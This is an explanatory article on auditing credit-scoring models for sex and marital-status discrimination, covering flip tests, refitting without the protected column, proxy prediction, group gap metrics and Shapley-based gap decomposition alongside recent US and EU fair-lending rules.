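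Until 2026, Regulation B addressed both the use of a protected attribute and differences in outcomes. The 2014 text in the Code of Federal Regulations stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", borrowed from employment law, to apply to lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, removed that test effective July 21, 2026. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender still may not consider sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, and it must judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards. A neutral feature is unlawful only if it works as a proxy and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or hurt a protected group.

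Two lawsuits seek to overturn the change, and civil rights and community development groups filed the second on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). As far as public reports show, neither court had ruled by early December. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in the second suit, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and over other loans under some state laws. Federal agencies are less likely to pursue such claims. The Federal Trade Commission stopped doing so in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

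Article 6 of the EU's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* bars discrimination in the conditions for getting consumer credit, on grounds that include sex, but allows different conditions if objective criteria justify them. These rules have applied since November 20, 2026. According to the National Law Review, the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, won't apply until December 2, 2027.

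Most of the tests below require the lender to know each applicant's sex, even if the model never uses it. Regulation B allows lenders to use otherwise restricted information to test themselves, but not to evaluate applicants. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* explains that this year's amendment to the AI Act widened the legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

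### The flip test

The simplest test changes the protected attribute in a person's row, leaves everything else alone and records the change in output:

$$\Delta(x) = f(\text{man},\, x_{\text{rest}}) - f(\text{woman},\, x_{\text{rest}})$$

In an additive model, the flip effect (the change in a person's score when only their gender is changed) equals the full coefficient for everybody. If a scorecard adds 10 points for men, the flip effect is 10 regardless of the group sizes or the background data. The mean absolute SHAP attribution, however, is 5 when half of the applicants are men and 1.8 when 90 percent are. The flip effect equals the SHAP attribution a person would get if the only reference row were their own row with the gender changed.

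The flip test can also find effects that cancel out in SHAP values. In the earlier scorecard, women score 40 at any income, while men score 30 at low incomes and 70 at high ones. SHAP attributes 0 to gender for everyone with a low income, but flipping gender from woman to man changes the score by −10 at low incomes and +30 at high ones. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the signed average is +10 and the average size is 20. Neither average shows that the effect changes direction with income, so it is better to report the flip effects separately for each income group.

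It is worth running the test on decisions as well as scores. In the scorecard with 2 points for men and 25 for marriage, there are only four possible scores:

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarried | 40 | 42 |
| Married | 65 | 67 |

Flipping gender changes an applicant's score by two points, and whether that changes the decision depends on the lender's cutoff. If the lender approves applicants with at least 60 points, flipping gender never changes a decision, but if the cutoff is 41, it changes the decision for every unmarried applicant, which is half of the people in the data.

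#### What the flip test misses

Flipping one column alone can create an unrealistic row, such as a female husband. In the married couples' scorecard that gives 30 points for "man" and −20 for "husband", flipping sex alone changes the score by 30 points. Flipping sex and relationship together changes it by 10, which is the difference between a husband's score and a wife's. It makes sense to flip columns together when one determines the other by definition, but changing income along with gender requires an assumption about how much gender affects income.

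Marital status has several values, so one flip is not enough. An analyst should compare each person's score as married, divorced, widowed and never married, since a model may penalize only one of these. In the earlier example where the scorecard took 20 points from divorced applicants, switching people between "married" and "never married" would miss the penalty.

The bigger limitation is that the flip test can't detect proxies. A model without a gender column has a flip effect of zero for gender, however it uses the other columns. Even in the invented scorecard, which does have a gender column, the flip effect accounts for only 2 of the 7 points that separate men and women.

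### Dropping the column and refitting

In the next test, the analyst removes the protected column, retrains the model and measures how much the predictions, the accuracy and the gap between groups change. Retraining alone also changes a model, so it helps to compare several refits with the column to several without it.

Suppose the invented lender removes gender and fits a new scorecard to the old scores, using only marital status. The best fit gives every applicant 40.8 points and adds 25.4 for those who are married. Changing an applicant's gender no longer changes the score, but men still average 56.0 points and women 51.0. The gap has fallen from 7 points to about 5.1. Removing gender eliminated its direct effect but left the larger part of the gap, which comes through marriage. The marriage bonus has also grown by 0.4 points, because married applicants in this population are more likely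 to be men and the bonus now includes a small part of the old gender effect.

A small change in accuracy or predictions after refitting without gender doesn't mean that the original model ignored gender, since other columns may carry the same information. The analyst should therefore also run a separate refit that removes sex, marital status and relationship together.

#### What happened in the census data

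Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, ran a similar test on the census income data. They retrained an income model with a penalty on the influence of sex. The sex column stayed in the table, but after retraining the model's output no longer depended on it.

| | Original model | After suppressing sex |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence of the output on sex | Yes | None |
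| Same predicted outcome as the original | | More than 98 percent of test rows |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.193 | 0.184 |

The demographic parity difference, which is the gap between men and women in average predictions or approval rates, shrank by less than a twentieth. Begley and colleagues found that the model had shifted its reliance to marital status and relationship, whose attributions both went up.

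Frye worked on both this paper and the earlier census experiment in which the marginal attribution for sex fell to zero. The gap is the new result, and it confirms that women's outcomes barely improved. The census data are an extreme case because the relationship column so often reveals sex. In a table without such a column, removing the dependence on sex could reduce the gap by more.

#### Removing an attribute without strengthening its proxies

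Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, distinguish direct discrimination, where decisions depend on the protected attribute itself, from induced discrimination, where removing the attribute increases the influence of features associated with it. Their running example is a model of loan interest rates. Past clerks charged less to people with higher salaries, *x*₁, and less to White applicants, so the rate was

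$$y = \beta_0 - x_1 - z$$

where *z* stands for race. The clerks didn't use zip code, *x*₂, but it has a correlation of *r* with race. A regression that includes race recovers the clerks' rule. A regression that leaves race out produces

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 - x_1 - r\,x_2$$

The new model charges people according to where they live, which the clerks never did. To see how much of the discrimination remains, suppose that race is +1 for half of the people and −1 for the other half, and that zip code, *x*₂, has mean 0, variance 1 and correlation *r* with race. Under the clerks' rule, the average rates of the two groups differed by 2. The new model multiplies *x*₂ by *r*, and *x*₂ averages *r* in one group and −*r* in the other, so the average rates now differ by 2*r*². That is 0.5 when the correlation is 0.5 and about 1.6 when it is 0.9.

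Grabowicz and colleagues propose removing the protected attribute's influence while keeping every other feature's influence unchanged. One of their methods trains the model with the attribute included, then averages its predictions over the attribute's possible values. In the loan example, race averages out to zero and the rate becomes β₀ − *x*₁, with no weight on zip code and no gap. In the invented scorecard, averaging over men and women gives everyone 41 points plus 25 for marriage. The gap is exactly 5, and the bonus for marriage doesn't grow.

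This suggests that any drop-and-refit test should also compare the remaining columns' attributions before and after the refit. If marital status or zip code becomes more important when gender or race is removed, it is probably acting as a proxy for the removed column.

The method protects only against proxies that appear when the column is removed. If the clerks had never seen applicants' race and had used zip code as a substitute, a model trained on their decisions would give race no weight and zip code full weight. Keeping the influence of zip code would then keep the discrimination. Grabowicz and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest first removing the effect of the protected attribute from features that it has unfairly influenced. Identifying those features requires judgment about the world, not just the data.

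### Predicting the attribute from the other features

An analyst can find out how much the remaining columns reveal about gender by training a second model to predict gender from them. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the second model gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for being male than it gives a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect prediction gives 1.

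Navya and colleagues did this with the Taiwanese credit data in twelve set-ups, which combined two types of model (logistic regression and XGBoost), three ways of handling the shortage of defaulters, and feature sets with and without demographic columns such as age and marital status. The highest AUC for predicting gender was 0.65. The set-ups with demographic columns did better than those with only financial ones. Age was the strongest predictor, followed by marital status. Among the financial columns, the credit limit and the latest bill were the most predictive.

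They conclude that gender "leaks" into credit models through proxies and that fairness audits fail to detect it. The result does show that removing the gender column doesn't remove all information about gender, but I would not conclude much more than that. The score of 0.65 is modest, and it was the best of twelve attempts. At that score, the second model would put a random man and a random woman in the wrong order about a third of the time.

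The AUC also doesn't show how heavily the credit model relies on those clues. In the invented scorecard, marital status predicts gender with an AUC of only 0.60, but it creates a 5-point gap because the scorecard gives it so much weight. A column that predicted gender perfectly would create no gap if the scorecard gave it no weight. The gap depends on both how well a column predicts gender and how heavily the model relies on it.

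Some good predictors of gender are also legal to use. Under Regulation B, a statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as it doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or older. In a US version of the Taiwanese model, the strongest predictor of gender could therefore be legal to use.

The test is still useful as a warning, because a very high AUC means that dropping the gender column will probably achieve little. To find which columns to examine next, the analyst can rank the second model's features and check which are also important in the credit model.

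### Comparing scores and errors between groups

The tests so far look for the causes of a difference. To measure the difference itself, the analyst compares the outcomes of men and women directly. Suppose the invented lender approves applicants with at least 60 points, so it approves everyone who is married and nobody else. Suppose also that 90 percent of married people and 80 percent of unmarried people would repay a loan, whatever their gender. For 100 men and 100 women, this gives:

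| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 57 | 50 |
| Approved | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay if approved | 86 | 84 |
| Would repay, and approved | 54 | 36 |
| Share of good payers who are approved | 63% | 43% |
| Would default, and approved | 6 | 4 |
| Share of defaulters who are approved | 43% | 25% |

The 20-percentage-point gap in approval rates is called the demographic parity difference. The ratio of the two approval rates, 0.67, is the disparate impact ratio, and equal rates would give 1. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same approval rate among good payers, and likewise among defaulters. The lender fails it by about 20 percentage points for good payers and 18 for defaulters.

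Men and women are almost equally likely to repay in this example, but the lender rejects 57 percent of the women who would have repaid and 37 percent of the men who would have repaid. The scorecard's 2 points for men don't cause this gap, because no decision depends on them.

A real lender would struggle to find this out, because it learns about repayment only for the loans it makes. Among approved applicants, 54 of 60 men and 36 of 40 women repay, or 90 percent of each group, so error rates calculated from past borrowers alone would suggest that the lender treats men and women equally. The lender can measure the gap in approvals without repayment data, which is one reason to report it first.

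However, a gap alone doesn't show why outcomes differ. Grabowicz and colleagues recall graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women were less successful overall but had applied more often to departments that admitted few people. Comparing men and women within each department is fairer in that case. This kind of comparison, called conditional demographic parity, requires someone to decide which features are legitimate reasons for a difference. If the invented lender compares men and women of the same marital status, the gap in scores falls from 7 points to 2. That comparison would be a poor defense in the United States, because lenders there aren't allowed to favor married applicants.

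A gap near zero can also be misleading. The models that Navya and colleagues trained showed almost no gap but were right only 76 to 78 percent of the time. About a quarter of the borrowers in their data defaulted, so always predicting repayment would be right about 75 percent of the time. Approval gaps tend to be small when a model rejects few people, so the analyst should also compare average scores and check the gap at stricter cutoffs.

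### Dividing the gap among the features

Begley and colleagues connect the two kinds of evidence by using Shapley values to divide the gap between groups instead of one person's score. Let *a* be 0 for men and 1 for women, and let *p(a)* be the share of people in each group. They replace the model's output with

$$g_a(x) = f(x)\cdot\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}$$

The function *g* leaves men's outputs positive, makes women's negative, and scales each group's outputs by the group's size. The software computes Shapley values for *g* as usual, filling in unknown features from the background data, and then averages them over everyone. These averages add up to the average output for men minus the average output for women, which is the demographic parity difference.

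There is a simpler way to get the same numbers. The fraction depends only on a person's actual group, even when the calculation changes the gender column, so it stays constant throughout that person's explanation. It can be taken outside the Shapley formula, and averaging over everyone then gives

$$\Phi_i = \mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid \text{man}] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid \text{woman}]$$

A feature's contribution to the gap in average predictions between men and women is its average signed SHAP value for men minus its average for women. An analyst who already has the SHAP values can calculate this in a spreadsheet, provided all the values were computed with the same background data.

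In the invented scorecard, the attribution for gender is +1 for men and −1 for women, a difference of 2. The attribution for marital status is +12.5 for married people and −12.5 for unmarried people. It averages +2.5 for men and −2.5 for women, a difference of 5, because a larger share of the men are married.

| | Bar in the SHAP plot | Flip effect | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 | 2 | 2 |
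| Marital status | 12.5 | 25 | 5 |

The bar for marital status is long mainly because the scorecard separates married people from unmarried people of the same gender. Marital status contributes to the gap between men and women only through the difference in their marriage rates.

In the census experiment, the share of the gap assigned to sex fell to zero after the second round of training, while the shares assigned to marital status and relationship rose. Begley and colleagues argue that this makes the method harder to manipulate. A developer can shift credit from one column to another but can't lower the total without reducing the gap itself.

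That is true of the total, but the split among features is no more reliable than any other set of SHAP values. The married couples' scorecard gives 30 points for "man" and −20 for "husband", so the method would assign 30 points of the gap to sex and −20 to relationship. An auditor should therefore group the two columns here too.

#### Differences in attributions between men and women

Navya and colleagues also compared attributions between men and women, using t-statistics, which divide a difference by its standard error. They report 2.4 for education, −2.1 for marital status and −7.0 for age, and infer that the model assesses men and women differently. But the average attribution for age can differ even if the model scores age the same way for everyone, because the men and women in the data may have different ages.

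The t-statistics are also a poor guide to the size of the differences, because they grow with the number of people. If the calculation used all 30,000 borrowers, a t-statistic of 7 would correspond to a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Differences in average attributions are more informative in the model's own units, such as points or percentage points of default risk.

#### Closing the gap by using the attribute

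Begley and colleagues then corrected the census model so that men and women received similar predictions on average. In the corrected model, marital status and other features still favored men, but sex and relationship favored women by almost the same amount.

An invented lender could do the same by replacing the 2 points for men with 5 points for women. Men would average 40 + 15 = 55 points and women 40 + 5 + 10 = 55. The gap would disappear, but the flip effect would grow from 2 points to 5. In the United States, this would solve an impact problem by creating a treatment problem, because Regulation B generally forbids lenders to consider sex. Grabowicz and colleagues report that some well-known methods for training fair models cause this kind of reverse discrimination or induce discrimination through associated features.

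Closing a gap may also make the model slightly less accurate. With one correction method, Begley and colleagues got 84.7 percent accuracy on the census data at a demographic parity difference of 0.1, and 83.3 percent at 0.01. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how serious an error is and on whether the recorded outcomes were themselves fair.

### Reading the results together

The table covers the eight combinations of attribution, flip effect and group gap for gender. "Attribution" means the mean absolute attribution. The examples are invented and give the three figures in points, in column order. Whether a figure counts as large depends on the lender's cutoff and the size of the other features' effects.

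| Attribution | Flip effect | Group gap | Likely meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Large | The model uses gender, and outcomes differ. Check how much of the gap comes directly from the column. | 10 points for men (5, 10, 10) |
| Large | Large | Small | The model uses gender, and other features offset the effect. | 5 points for women and 25 for marriage (2.5, 5, 0) |
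| Large | Small | Large | The value function is probably conditional, and a proxy is at work. Recompute the marginal version. | Conditional values for a scorecard that gives 10 points to husbands and ignores sex (2.5, 0, 10) |
| Large | Small | Small | The flips may cancel out. Look at them one by one, and check the value function. | Men gain 10 at high incomes and lose 10 at low ones (2.5, 0, 0) |
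| Small | Large | Large | The plot understates the effect, often because one group is small. | 10 points for men, who are 90 percent of applicants (1.8, 10, 10) |
| Small | Large | Small | As above, but another feature offsets the effect. | The same, but women earn 10 points more on average from another feature (1.8, 10, 0) |
| Small | Small | Large | Other features produce the gap. Find them, and ask whether the lender can justify them. | 2 points for men and 25 for marriage (1, 2, 7) |
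| Small | Small | Small | These tests have found nothing. Check error rates and smaller groups before stopping. | No points for gender, and equal marriage rates (0, 0, 0) |

A SHAP plot is most likely to hide the seventh combination, and the census model was close to it after Begley and colleagues suppressed sex. Someone who looked only at the plot would see no problem. The gap in outcomes isn't enough on its own either, because it doesn't show whether the model uses the column, which matters a great deal in the United States now that the federal rule covers only intentional discrimination.

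The drop-and-refit and proxy tests help explain the rows with a large gap and a small flip effect. If removing marital status and relationship closes the gap, it probably came from those columns. If the gap stays, it comes from less obvious columns, and predicting gender from the other features can suggest which ones.

The analyst should repeat these tests for marital status. In the invented scorecard, marriage has a flip effect of 25 points. The gap between married and unmarried applicants is just over 25 points because married applicants are also more often men. These results put marital status in the first row, although gender is in the seventh.

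### What a written finding should state

Readers need to know how the analyst produced a SHAP result to interpret it. The table gives an entry for each item, based on the invented scorecard and a sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

| Item | Entry for the invented scorecard |
|---|---|
| Value function | Marginal, with every coalition evaluated |
| Background | All 2,000 applicants, half of them men |
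| Encoding | One yes/no column for gender and one for marriage, with divorced, widowed and never-married people all counted as unmarried |
| Scale | Points, with approval at 60 or more |
| Attributions | Mean absolute values of 1 for gender and 12.5 for marriage |
| Flip test | 2 points for gender, with no decisions changed |
| Refit without gender | Gap of 5.1 points |
| Prediction of gender from marital status | AUC of 0.60 |
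| Gap in average scores | 7 points (95 percent interval 5.9 to 8.1) |
| Approval rates | 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women |

The interval describes only how much the gap might vary with another sample of applicants. For a model the lender trained on data, the finding should also include the range across refits, and the software version and mode. The table should also list any test the analyst skipped and the reason. For example, if the lender has no repayment data for rejected applicants, the analyst should write that they couldn't compare error rates for everyone.

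The wording of the summary needs as much care, because many people will read nothing else. A lender with this scorecard might write:

> SHAP analysis shows that gender has almost no effect on our credit decisions.

The SHAP values described points, not decisions, and they left out what happens through marriage. An accurate version would be:

> Changing an applicant's recorded gender moves the score by 2 points and changes no decision at our cutoff of 60. However, we approve 60 percent of men and only 40 percent of women, because the scorecard adds 25 points for marriage and a larger share of the men are married.
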